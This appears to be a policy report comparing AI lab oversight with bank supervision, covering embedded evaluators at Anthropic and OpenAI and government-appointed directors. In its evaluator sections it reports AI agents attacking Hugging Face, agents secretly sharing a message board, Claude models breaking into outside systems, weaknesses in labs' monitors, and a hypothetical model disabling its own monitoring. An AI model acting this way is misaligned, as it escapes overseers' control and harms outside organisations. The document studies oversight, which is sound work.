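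Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser (2020), in *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance*, used the boundaries of the Federal Reserve's districts to study the effect of supervision. From records of supervisors' working time, they found that the largest banks in each district got more attention, even after accounting for size, complexity, risk and other characteristics. Suppose two similar banks each have $20 billion in assets, but one is the third largest in its district and the other is the fifteenth largest in a district with more big banks. The first will tend to get more of the examiners' time just because of where it is.

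The economists matched top-ranked banks with similar banks that ranked lower in their own districts. The top-ranked banks had less risky loans and less volatile results, and industry downturns hurt them less. They did not grow more slowly or earn lower profits. Stockholders may still have given up some returns for the added safety. In an earlier summary, Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser (2016) noted that these banks' stocks had lower risk and correspondingly lower returns.

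The method assumes that a high rank affects a bank's risk only by bringing it more supervision. A region's leading bank might also be more cautious because it is prominent locally or has steadier customers, and matching can't remove such differences unless they appear in the data. The three economists worked at the New York Fed when they first published the results, so they were studying the effects of their own institution's work. Even so, their design deals with the main problem in earlier comparisons.

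Kandrac and Schlusche (2021), in *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking*, studied a more abrupt change. In the 1980s, officials ordered the office that supervised savings institutions across several southern states to move from Little Rock, Arkansas, to Dallas. According to Bank Director's *When All the Examiners Left*, 37 of the supervision department's 48 employees left rather than relocate. Most of the 11 who stayed were low-level administrators. Two field agents remained to monitor almost 500 institutions across 550,000 square miles.

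The institutions still had to follow the same regulations as those elsewhere, but hardly anyone was checking. They made riskier loans, grew faster and relied more on low-quality capital, and more of them failed. The failures also cost more, partly because officials took longer to close insolvent institutions. In 1986 the national regulator brought in 250 staff from other districts for six weeks of intensive examinations. An earlier draft by Kandrac and Schlusche (2017) reports that the extra risk-taking then stopped.

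A regional slump could also have caused failures, and falling oil prices did hurt the Texas economy in those years. To check this, the economists looked at similar institutions that answered to a different supervisor. These showed none of the same patterns, according to a later draft, Kandrac and Schlusche (2018). That result and the end of the risk-taking when examiners returned make a strong case that supervision mattered. The evidence is stronger on the difference between normal supervision and almost none than on the benefit of giving a bank a few more examiners.

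One study also found that banks became less risky after regulators took public enforcement action against them, according to a survey of research published on Liberty Street Economics, the New York Fed's research blog.

None of this evidence shows that supervision prevents rare disasters. Suppose a catastrophe strikes one unsupervised firm in a thousand each year, and supervision halves the chance. If researchers followed 100 supervised firms and 100 unsupervised ones for 20 years, they would expect one catastrophe among the supervised firms and two among the unsupervised. Chance could easily produce that difference or reverse it. Both studies avoided this problem by measuring things that happen often, such as risky lending, or by counting failures among hundreds of small institutions. There are only a handful of frontier AI labs, and they have a short history.

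In banking, reducing everyday risk probably also reduces the chance of disaster, because bad loans and thin capital contribute to both. The connection may be looser in AI, where a lab could have fewer minor incidents but still miss an unfamiliar capability that causes serious harm. The banking evidence is still relevant to labs because it suggests that companies can take more risk when supervisors stop looking, even if the written rules stay the same.

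### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors found many of its problems but failed to get them fixed. The California bank served technology companies and their investors. It had a state charter, so the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco supervised both the bank and its parent, working with a state regulator.

The company tripled in size between 2019 and 2021. Most of its deposits were above the limit for federal insurance, which gave customers a strong reason to withdraw their money at the first sign of trouble. It had put much of the money into long-term securities, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. On March 8, 2023, it announced that it had sold $21 billion of securities at a loss and needed to raise capital. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and management expected to lose another $100 billion the day after. The state closed the bank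 on March 10. The collapse cost the federal deposit insurance fund an estimated $16.1 billion, according to beSpacific.

Silicon Valley Bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as its peers, according to the Federal Reserve's *Executive Summary* of its own review. The oldest dated from June 2019. Fifteen of the 31 were at least 16 months old, including six about liquidity that had been open since November 2021. The bank was not unusually slow, since the biggest New York companies had taken about 16 months on average to fix their findings, but it had less time before it failed.

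The findings also missed part of the danger. Supervisors saw weaknesses in how the bank managed interest-rate risk in 2020, 2021 and 2022, but until November 2022 they raised them only as advice. The bank had been breaching its own limits on long-term interest-rate risk, on and off, since 2017. A common measure of funding made its deposits look stable because it counted large, uninsured accounts as "core" deposits. Examiners had the account data but relied on this standard category, which hid the risk, much as the staff at Davis-Besse had treated acid on the reactor lid as routine.

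Supervisors were also slow to change the bank's ratings. They rated its liquidity "Strong", the top grade, every year from 2017 to 2021. The Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas* quotes their May 2021 report, which described management as "reactive as opposed to proactive" in identifying some risks but still rated it satisfactory. They did not lower any rating until August 2022.

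In its review, the Federal Reserve identified several reasons for the delay:

- **The handover between teams.** The company's growth moved it into a category with stricter supervision in 2021, and a new, larger team took over. That autumn the team considered a lower rating for governance, but officials thought it was too soon after the previous team had rated the company satisfactory.
- **The need for agreement.** The San Francisco Fed formally had authority over ratings but in practice sought agreement from the Board's staff in Washington, who also graded its work. For 2022, those staff rated its supervision of large banks "Strong".
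- **The standard of proof.** Staff said they felt pressure from about 2018 to reduce the burden on banks and gather more evidence before acting. No written policy required this. In 2021 they told the company to expect a memorandum of understanding about its information technology, then dropped it because they thought policymakers would not support it.
- **Time and staff.** Scheduled hours of supervision at the company fell by more than 40% between 2017 and 2020, partly because of the pandemic. Across the Federal Reserve, supervision staff shrank by 3% between 2016 and 2022 while banks' assets grew by 37%.

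After the downgrade in August 2022, supervisors began drafting another memorandum of understanding. It was still a draft more than seven months later, partly because officials were considering whether to wait for the results of further examinations. In the meantime, on December 1, the team warned leaders in San Francisco and staff in Washington that customers had already withdrawn a net $49 billion that year and that liquidity was the company's greatest weakness in a recession, according to the Federal Reserve's chapter on supervision.

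The company's directors were in no better position. Management's updates did not properly highlight the liquidity problems to the full board until November 2022, a year after supervisors issued their six findings. The directors often treated those findings as paperwork to complete, and one told supervisors that controls always lag growth.

Barr, then in charge of supervision, led the review, which put some of the blame on policies adopted before he took office. The review acknowledges that the effect of those policies is hard to judge and that one failure cannot show how much each cause contributed. Earlier pressure might have made the bank raise capital or hold more cash, but nobody can be sure that it would have survived.

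### More force or better focus

In testimony published by the House Oversight Committee (2023), a critic of the Federal Reserve argued instead that examiners had begun to act like management consultants, and that they needed to focus on the core risks to a bank's finances more than they needed to be tougher. The findings give him some support. About a dozen of the 31 concerned computer systems, data or cybersecurity, while only one dealt directly with interest-rate risk. But the six liquidity findings did concern a core risk, and supervisors let them stand for 16 months. The Federal Reserve Inspector General's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) recommended attention to both future risks and financial indicators.

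The Federal Reserve has since moved towards the critic's view. In principles published in November 2025, it told examiners to concentrate on material financial risks and give less weight to banks' procedures and documentation. It also planned to cut the staff of the Board's supervision division by about 30% by the end of 2026.

Before a rule change that month, a large company needed passing ratings for capital, liquidity and governance to count as well managed. Now it can have a mildly deficient rating in one of the three. Silicon Valley Bank's parent had passing ratings for capital and liquidity and a mildly deficient one for governance in August 2022, so under the new rule it would have counted as well managed seven months before it collapsed.

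A narrower focus could still help if examiners use the time they save to examine the largest financial risks. But poor governance often shows up before the losses do, and examiners may now have more trouble acting on it. Kandrac and Schlusche studied a district that lost nearly all its examiners, so their results are a poor guide to the effect of a 30% cut. Any extra risk may also stay hidden until interest rates or loan losses next put banks under strain.

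## What have embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI shown so far?

On September 12, 2026, Amodei published an essay arguing that AI companies should improve their models more slowly. He also promised to let independent evaluators work inside Anthropic. Altman said OpenAI would give outside evaluators similar access, according to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. Both companies described access like an employee's, which NRC inspectors have by law at nuclear plants. Later that month, both signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement in which AI companies promised to work with an independent auditor or evaluator.

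The two companies then agreed to quite different terms with their evaluators. Anthropic announced its main arrangement on October 15 and OpenAI announced its own on November 16, so neither has run for long. Most of the evidence on what evaluators can find from inside a company comes from earlier document reviews and shorter visits.

### Anthropic's terms

Anthropic has given office space and company hardware to six employees of METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a California nonprofit that studies the abilities and risks of AI models. They can use internal systems roughly as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams do, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic does not let them see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. It fears that architecture details could leak, because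 evaluators may also work for its competitors, but says it will generally try to share these details when the stakes justify it.

The French technology site Clubic reports that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR's team as they would with a colleague who works on alignment, the problem of making models behave as their developers intend. In return, the team has signed binding agreements and works apart from the rest of METR. Even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see what the team is doing.

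METR can publish its assessments of risks, incidents and safety practices without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories such as customer data, privileged information and some architecture details, according to CNA. If METR thinks a redaction goes too far, it can say so publicly without revealing the redacted text. METR therefore has more freedom to publish than a bank examiner, whose findings usually stay confidential. Reuters had reported earlier the same week that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what reviewers could publish, to protect their trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had recently become more open.

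Only METR has this level of access. Anthropic is setting up three tiers. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can challenge. Those in the top tier also get access like an employee's. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the lowest tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access afterwards.

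A practical reason to start evaluators with limited access is that Anthropic can find out whether they keep secrets and do good work before showing them more. But Anthropic also decides who gets more access, so evaluators who want it have a reason not to annoy the company.

### OpenAI's terms

OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations, each with its own task. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, quotes the terms at length.

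Apollo Research has a team of six working at OpenAI for four months to examine whether models could secretly work against their developers. The team will assess four claims: that training did not encourage models to subvert safeguards, that demanding tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not tried it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. For the first stage, OpenAI is giving the team access to selected models, including unreleased ones, along with training data, test results and records of behaviour its monitors flagged.

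METR is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for successful attempts at tasks. METR sets its own priorities within that run. It had wanted to do a much broader survey, and OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote to its announcement that the agreed scope is narrower. The two organisations have provisionally agreed on a second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, but have not yet settled its scope.

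Transluce has six weeks to judge the quality and coverage of the alignment tests that OpenAI runs late in a model's training. It hopes to return for about eight weeks in early 2027 to learn, among other things, how those tests' results affect decisions to release a model. Goodfire studies what happens inside models and will help OpenAI monitor and debug training runs. Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Zvi thinks it looks much like contract work.

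The table compares these terms with METR's at Anthropic.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | METR at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI | Goodfire at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headcount | Six | Six | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| Length | No end date reported | Four months | One training run at first | Six weeks, with about eight more planned | Not reported |
| Access to staff | Staff may share information as with a colleague | Approved contacts; can request others | Not reported in detail | Approved researchers | Not reported in detail |
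| Internal messages | Internal tools broadly like those of Anthropic's risk teams | No Slack | No Slack | No Slack | No Slack |
| Choice of questions | Broad: risks, incidents and company practices | Four agreed claims | Own priorities within one run | OpenAI's alignment tests | Training, debugging and alignment |
| Right to publish | No approval needed; narrow redactions that METR can contest | Two reports, with redactions that Apollo can explain | Findings after redaction | Nothing on models used only inside OpenAI | Some findings as work proceeds |
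| Who pays | METR | Not reported | METR accepts no payment | Not reported | Not reported |

### The dispute over "employee-like access"

Critics say OpenAI's terms fall well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI employees' Slack messages. She also said only two of the four seemed really able to talk to employees, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. If an employee outside Apollo's approved list contacts its team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before they can have a substantive conversation.

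Apollo may publish information from a conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. OpenAI may also redact confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but it may not redact information simply because a finding is unfavourable.

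Mother Jones, a magazine whose parent company is suing OpenAI, reports that OpenAI can withhold material from Apollo on grounds of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty. It also reports that OpenAI often approves each member of an evaluation team.

Letting evaluators speak freely only with people the company has picked seriously limits what they can learn. They cannot compare answers as bank examiners do, and they may never meet an engineer who disagrees. Access to Slack matters for a similar reason, because an engineer might mention an odd test result there weeks before anyone puts it in a document.

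OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It said evaluators can ask to speak to people not on the list and can ask OpenAI to confirm things they learned informally. In the announcement, quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI also offered source code, training data and model checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved during training. This material is unusually sensitive and may be more useful than Slack for a narrow technical question.

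The larger weakness, which Zvi notes, is that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Resident inspectors at nuclear plants spend much of their time on the equivalent task. OpenAI's evaluators might produce excellent research on whether models deceive people and still not find out that managers had skipped a promised test.

Companies have reason to worry about leaks. METR's *Updates* reports two security incidents in 2026, in which attackers stole a key that gave access to public models and later probed METR's publicly accessible systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information. Anthropic has the same worry but has still given METR much broader access, which suggests that OpenAI could do more without giving up all its precautions.

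### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Before it announced these terms, OpenAI dismissed three safety employees for what it called "violating our policies on accessing and handling sensitive company information" (CNBC, 2026). Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe OpenAI fired them because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators. Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for the two organisations that investigated its agents' attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

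Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak and worried that someone would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders. OpenAI disputed the two men's account and said it remained committed to embedding outside assessors. When the terms came out, all three former employees described them as a retreat from Altman's promise. Korbak called the promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to "quietly walk back".

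The public evidence does not show why OpenAI dismissed the employees. Both explanations could be partly true, because an employee who shows evaluators more than the company has cleared may be both helping the evaluation and breaking company policy. OpenAI decides what its employees may show evaluators and can discipline those who show more, whereas federal law sets that limit at a nuclear plant. Even if the dismissals were justified, colleagues who are unsure what they may share will probably tell evaluators less.

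### Accenture and the question of independence

Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was Accenture, a consulting company it already did business with. Anthropic announced on September 18 that Accenture's AI business, Faculty, would assess alignment, test safeguards and red-team models, which means deliberately trying to make them misbehave. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reports that the evaluators will have access "comparable to an employee's", although the details were unsettled. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in the work over five years, and Anthropic is paying for Accenture's part directly.

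In December 2025, Accenture and Anthropic had announced a joint business group to help other companies adopt Anthropic's Claude models, and planned to train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use them. Accenture therefore has a commercial interest in Claude's reputation. NPR reported in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that neither company's announcement of the evaluation work addressed this conflict. Anthropic did not respond to NPR's questions, and Accenture referred NPR to the announcements.

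On the day of the Accenture announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published an open letter calling for embedded evaluators to be "meaningfully independent". They wrote that, at a minimum, frontier AI companies should not own or govern an evaluator or have other significant business with it, and that an evaluator's pay should not depend on its findings. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that the joint business group is hard to reconcile with the condition on other business. Anthropic's direct payment to Accenture breaks the letter's terms only if the amount depends on what Accenture finds.

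But Anthropic's own requirements go further than the letter. According to Clubic, Anthropic says an evaluator should not depend on it financially. Anthropic defends paying Accenture by citing the "importance and urgency of this work" and says that in the long term the money should come from pooled or government sources. That would resemble the NRC's fees on the nuclear industry, except that nuclear companies do not choose their inspectors.

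METR is in a better financial position. It takes no payment from AI companies, and it raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024. METR's *Featured Research* acknowledges that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access to models and tokens, the units in which companies meter model use. METR has said this gives it a reason to stay on good terms with AI companies. It also works in a research centre that hosts some AI lab staff, and some of its own staff have close personal relationships with people at the labs. Critics including David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, question its independence from Anthropic.

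Some of these ties are hard to avoid. Robin Bloomfield, who has worked on nuclear safety and on AI evaluation for the British government, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have had contact with the companies during their careers.

### What evaluators have found

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are the longest record of what an outsider can do with confidential information. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examines whether two Claude models might act on their own in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe. Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report, an internal critique by one of its own teams, and sample data from alignment tests. METR also interviewed key employees and asked whether anyone had blown the whistle over the report.

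METR agreed that the risk was low, though it thought the models might be able to reason towards harmful goals without this becoming obvious in Anthropic's tests. An earlier version of the review listed 17 minor and six significant issues, and the final version listed nine minor and three significant ones. Some were dropped because Anthropic improved its report in response. METR could also compare the redacted and unredacted texts, and it told readers the redactions were reasonable. Anthropic added some information to the public version on METR's recommendation. The arrangement gave METR some influence over what Anthropic told the public, but the review covered models that Anthropic had already released.

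Later reviews were more critical. METR again saw an unredacted report on Claude Opus 4.6, and reviewed two successive versions of it in March (METR, 2026). In May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's report did not adequately support the company's claims about the risks of using AI to automate AI research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used its model. METR considered the survey weak evidence because of its sample and question design, and METR's own earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. METR also thought the argument left out the possibility that AI research could speed up substantially at an earlier stage.

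METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* reached the same verdict. This is good evidence that METR will contradict Anthropic on an important question, despite the free access and personal ties. However, the review covered only Opus 4.6 and less capable models, not the newer Claude Mythos Preview. A reviewer who waits for a company to finish a report will often be assessing a model that is no longer the newest, which is one reason to put evaluators inside the lab.

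Evaluators have also tested the systems that labs use to monitor their own AI agents (models that carry out tasks with some independence). In the spring of 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks testing some of these systems at Anthropic and found several new weaknesses. METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people might lose control of AI, each sent one researcher to do similar work at OpenAI from July 21 to August 11. The two researchers could see internal code and documentation and speak to some technical staff, but OpenAI had them escorted on site, and the devices it issued them never left the building, according to Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

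The two researchers found several vulnerabilities and gave OpenAI a 61-page report. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the ones affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes. The public received only a broad summary, ten weeks after the exercise ended. OpenAI could redact the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what it removed. By contrast, an NRC inspector who finds a faulty valve can check the repair and report the result without asking the plant's owner.

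In August, two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days on OpenAI's premises investigating the Hugging Face incident, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI had planned for two days, then invited them back twice. METR took no payment. The investigators found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep separate, had been using a shared message board.

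Greenblatt (2026) notes in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that OpenAI defined the period that counted as part of the incident. The investigators also had too much material to read themselves, so they left much of the analysis to AI agents. Greenblatt later wrote that the agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. According to Redwood Research's report, OpenAI redacted nothing important to the conclusions beyond what the report discloses. That helps readers trust the published findings, but it doesn't show what the team would have found with a wider scope.

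According to The Decoder, METR had already said that a thorough inquiry would need the ability to run every model involved, complete records of what the agents did, interviews with staff, and a way to search the training data for similar incidents. Six days would be short for all of that, even with full cooperation.

On October 20 and November 5, METR published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report. These reviews do not yet show what daily access adds, because Anthropic had already finished the report and METR could do this kind of review before it had an office there. METR is also investigating the incidents in which Claude models broke into outside organisations' systems during tests, and that investigation could show more about what daily access adds.

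### How close this comes to a resident inspector

Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place in large banks, but admits the comparison is imperfect. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs thinks the comparison counts against Anthropic. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, because keeping up with the internal documents would take most of their time. The New York Fed's bank teams were about twice that size, even without their specialists. METR covers fewer subjects than a bank examiner, so it may not need as many people, but it has fewer than 50 full-time staff, and teams of six at six labs would take up 36 of them.

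The difference in legal powers matters more. In the earlier example of the model that disables its own logging during training, a METR evaluator at Anthropic could find the result in an internal system or hear about it from a colleague. The evaluator could ask for the logs, tell managers that the explanation was weak, and eventually publish an assessment that Anthropic could not veto. But the evaluator could not stop Anthropic from continuing the training in the meantime, and would have no agency to call.

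At OpenAI, whether the evaluators found the problem would depend largely on where it appeared. METR might find it if it happened in the one run METR is studying. Apollo might find it if OpenAI's monitors were still working and had flagged it. An engineer who was not on Apollo's list could not explain the problem to Apollo informally. Transluce might notice that OpenAI's tests were poor at catching this kind of behaviour, but could not publish the results if the model was for internal use only.

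The programmes therefore test one part of the resident-inspector model. They suggest that outsiders can work with a lab's most sensitive material, understand it well enough to find important faults, and criticise the company afterwards. A future inspectorate could borrow their methods and perhaps hire some of their people. But inspectors are most valuable when a company would prefer not to cooperate, and here the companies chose the evaluators and agreed to every question. No embedded evaluator is known to have delayed a release or stopped a training run.

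When no law requires more, a company can give evaluators outside these programmes very little access. OpenAI agreed to let SecureBio test its Astra model for five business days before release, but SecureBio says it got four. According to a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power" and that only a legal mandate would change this.

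Some legislators want to give private evaluators a formal role in law. The FRONTIER Act would use independent verification organisations. Under a proposal from the nonprofit Fathom, these organisations would need a government licence to test whether companies meet safety criteria. Governor Gavin Newsom of California has signed two bills on the subject, one of which creates a state registry of AI auditors. Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, argues that without government oversight evaluators could come to depend on the labs for revenue and "start rubber-stamping stuff". A licence that an agency could withdraw would give evaluators a reason to be strict. To do a resident inspector's job, they would also need the right to enter a lab without its consent, and an official with the power to act on their findings.

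## What may government-appointed directors do, and what have they achieved?

A director can vote against a decision that an embedded evaluator could only criticize. This vote matters because Delaware law requires a corporation's business to be "managed by or under the direction of a board of directors" unless the law or the company's charter provides otherwise (quoted in Bainbridge, 2008, *The New Corporate Governance in Theory and Practice*). Both Anthropic and OpenAI's for-profit company are Delaware corporations.

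A government could gain board seats without buying much stock, because a company's charter can create a special class of shares whose holder chooses certain directors. Anthropic has done this for an independent trust, which can appoint some of the company's directors and eventually a majority. McDonnell and Rozenshtein (2024), in *The Promise and Perils of Nontraditional Corporate AI Governance*, suggest that regulators could insist on public directors or board observers at AI labs. They want the government to have only one or a few seats, which would give it information and some voice but not control. The American Action Forum notes that the Clayton Act, an antitrust law, bars anyone from serving as a director of two competing firms, so the government would need a different person at each lab.

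### Whom a public director serves

Under ordinary Delaware law, a public director's fiduciary duty would be to the company, not to the government. The Delaware Supreme Court applied this rule strictly in *Weinberger v. UOP* (1983). Two directors of UOP also worked for its majority owner, Signal, which wanted to buy out the other stockholders. Their study for Signal, which used UOP's information, found that the shares would be a good investment at any price up to $24. Signal offered $21, and UOP's other directors never saw the study. The court held that the two men had breached their duty to UOP. A public director who used a lab's confidential test results to help an agency draft an order against the lab could face a similar accusation.

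The duty also affects how a director may vote. McDonnell and Rozenshtein explain that in an ordinary Delaware company, stockholders' returns should prevail when safety and profit conflict. In practice, directors have considerable discretion, because courts rarely second-guess decisions a board made carefully and in good faith. In the training run described earlier, where a model switched off its own monitoring, a director could justify voting for a pause by arguing that an accident would ruin the company. The vote would be harder to justify if the harm would fall only on outsiders.

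Both labs are now public benefit corporations, which removes much of that difficulty. Their directors must balance stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people the company materially affects and a public benefit named in its charter. A public director could therefore vote for the pause to protect outsiders. But the other directors could also lawfully vote to carry on, because courts will accept almost any balance struck by informed and disinterested directors. Generally, only stockholders with at least 2% of the shares can sue to enforce the duty. McDonnell and Rozenshtein think public benefit status does little by itself to stop companies from putting profit first.

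OpenAI accepted a stricter rule in 2025, when it agreed with the attorneys general of Delaware and California that the directors of its for-profit company would consider only its mission, not stockholders' returns, on questions of safety and security. A government-appointed director there would have a strong legal argument for a pause, but would still have only one vote.

Directors must also make a good-faith effort to watch for serious risks. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court let stockholders sue the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream company whose contaminated products had killed three people. According to the complaint, the board had no regular process for hearing about food safety. A public director could cite that case to persuade a lab's board to require monthly reports from its safety team. This might be more useful than a dissenting vote, because the other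 directors could be sued too and would have their own reason to agree.

### What a director may see and tell

Section 220 of Delaware's corporation law lets a director examine the company's books and records for any purpose reasonably related to the job. If the company refuses, it has to prove in court that the purpose is improper. Stockholders have a weaker right and must justify their requests first.

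In the training run example, the director could demand the safety team's report and the messages in which managers discussed it. It is less clear whether "books and records" would cover the raw logs, and the section gives no right to question engineers or rerun the test. A lawsuit would probably not end before the decision was made. The director would also have to hear about the result first, and when OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman in 2023, they complained that he had not been consistently candid with them.

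Passing on information is harder than getting it, because the duty of loyalty normally requires a director to keep the company's secrets. Directors who represent a particular stockholder are a partial exception. In *Kalisman v. Friedman* (2013), Delaware's Court of Chancery said that when everyone understands a director to be a stockholder's representative, the stockholder may generally see what the director sees. A government with a special share could try to rely on this exception, but an agency without stock would have a weaker claim. A government that received secrets as an owner and then used them as a regulator would also face the problem in *Weinberger*. Directors can generally report crimes, but a lab may not be breaking the law when its model disables the monitoring.

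A board can also keep a director away from a decision. The majority may set up a committee and give it most of the board's powers. In *Kalisman*, the court said that a majority could not simply hide information from a director it disliked, but it recognised three ways to limit what a director sees:

- The director can agree to the limit in advance.
- The board can openly form a committee without the director, and the committee can take its own legal advice.
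- Once a director and the company are clearly opponents in a dispute, the company can keep its lawyers' advice on that dispute from the director.

A lab could therefore send all decisions about training runs to a committee that excludes the public director. At OpenAI, a director without a seat on the safety and security committee would miss many of the most important discussions.

### What Congress would have to change

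Congress could override these rules, since federal law prevails over conflicting state corporate law. It could also require AI developers to obtain a federal charter, a proposal that McDonnell and Rozenshtein discuss, and let a regulator set the terms. For a public director to be a useful source of information for the government, a statute would need to change most of the following.

| Ordinary position | What the statute could provide |
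|---|---|
| Directors must keep company secrets | The public director may report to a named agency, and no company agreement or policy can prevent it |
| Directors owe loyalty to the company and its stockholders | Reporting to the agency or voting for public safety does not breach that duty |
| The board can send a decision to a committee | The public director may sit on any committee that handles safety decisions |
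| Showing legal advice to outsiders can make it available to people suing the company | Sharing it with the agency does not, as is already the case for banks and their regulators |
| Stockholders can usually remove directors | Only the appointing authority can remove the public director, and only for misconduct or neglect |
| Directors rely on managers for information | The public director has a technical staff with accounts on the lab's systems |

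The Sanders bill addresses the second row by making public safety a proper purpose for its representatives. Reporting to government also has some precedent, since some foreign-owned defence contractors already have security-cleared directors with duties to the government. The main drawback is that other directors would know that anything they said could reach the agency. They might settle difficult questions by telephone beforehand, so that the meeting the public director attended would be a formality.

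### Stone's public directors

Christopher Stone, a law professor, proposed a more ambitious plan than a single seat. In his 1975 book *Where the Law Ends*, he argued that fines do little to change large companies, because stockholders bear the cost and managers keep their jobs. He also thought that bad news tends not to reach senior managers. A division they judge by its profits may not tell them that a product is dangerous. Hirschtick (1976), in the review *Stone*, describes how public directors were meant to address both problems.

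A new Federal Corporations Commission would appoint general public directors to the largest companies (262 on 1973 figures), with more directors at larger companies. They would work half-time, with a staff, and have nine main functions, including acting as the company's conscience, checking whether it was obeying the law and providing a hotline for employees to report problems. Other parts of the plan would remove executives from the board and give all directors more information and staff.

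Courts or agencies would appoint special public directors to companies that kept breaking the law, or to companies in an industry with a particular problem, such as the health of asbestos workers. These directors would work closely on that problem. California courts could already appoint a temporary director when a board was deadlocked, so the idea had some basis in existing law.

The hotline and staff address the weakest point in a public director's position. At the lab in the earlier example, an engineer who thought managers were explaining away the test could call the director's office, and a specialist on the staff could examine the logs before the next board meeting. Congress never created the commission, so nobody knows how well this would work. Hirschtick doubted that the general directors could manage everything Stone asked of them. Stone wrote that the system would justify itself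 even if it only reminded companies of their obligations, but at an AI lab that would be a poor return on the cost.

### The Union Pacific

Congress gave the Union Pacific land and lent it government bonds to help it build the eastern part of the first railroad across the American West. In return, the president could appoint two of the company's directors in 1862 and five of its 20 directors from 1864. The 1864 law solved several of the problems described above by requiring at least one government director on every committee. The government directors also had to inspect the line in person, answer questions from the Secretary of the Interior, and tell him anything his department ought to know.

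The Crédit Mobilier scandal happened anyway. Davis explains in *The Union Pacific Railway* (1894) that the leading investors expected to profit from building the railroad and doubted that running it would pay. They bought a second company, Crédit Mobilier, to do the construction. As the railroad's directors, they then approved the price it paid to their own company. In 1867 the railroad gave Oakes Ames, an investor and congressman, a contract worth about $47 million for 667 miles. He transferred it to seven trustees, who passed the profits to Crédit Mobilier's stockholders.

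A congressional committee estimated that the builders made a profit of $23 million after spending $51 million. Another writer put the profit at only $8 million on $70 million. The profit is hard to estimate partly because the builders took much of their payment in stocks and bonds of uncertain value.

Newspapers reported in 1872 that Ames had bribed members of Congress with Crédit Mobilier stock, and a House committee published its findings the next year in *Credit Mobilier Investigation*. The House formally condemned Ames and another congressman, James Brooks. Brooks was also one of the government directors, whom the president appointed to protect the public. Investigators concluded that he had taken a share of the profits by obtaining Crédit Mobilier stock in his son-in-law's name.

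Another director, the railroad's vice-president Thomas Durant, did stop one expensive deal. In January 1867, the board voted to pay Crédit Mobilier $50,000 a mile for 58 miles of finished track. An earlier contract had priced the same stretch at about $20,000 a mile, not counting bridges, stations and equipment. Durant filed a written protest and got a court to block the payment. He had devised much of the scheme and was quarrelling with the other investors, so he was not acting as a guardian of the public interest. But his case shows that a single director with a lawyer and a strong motive could block a payment the board had approved.

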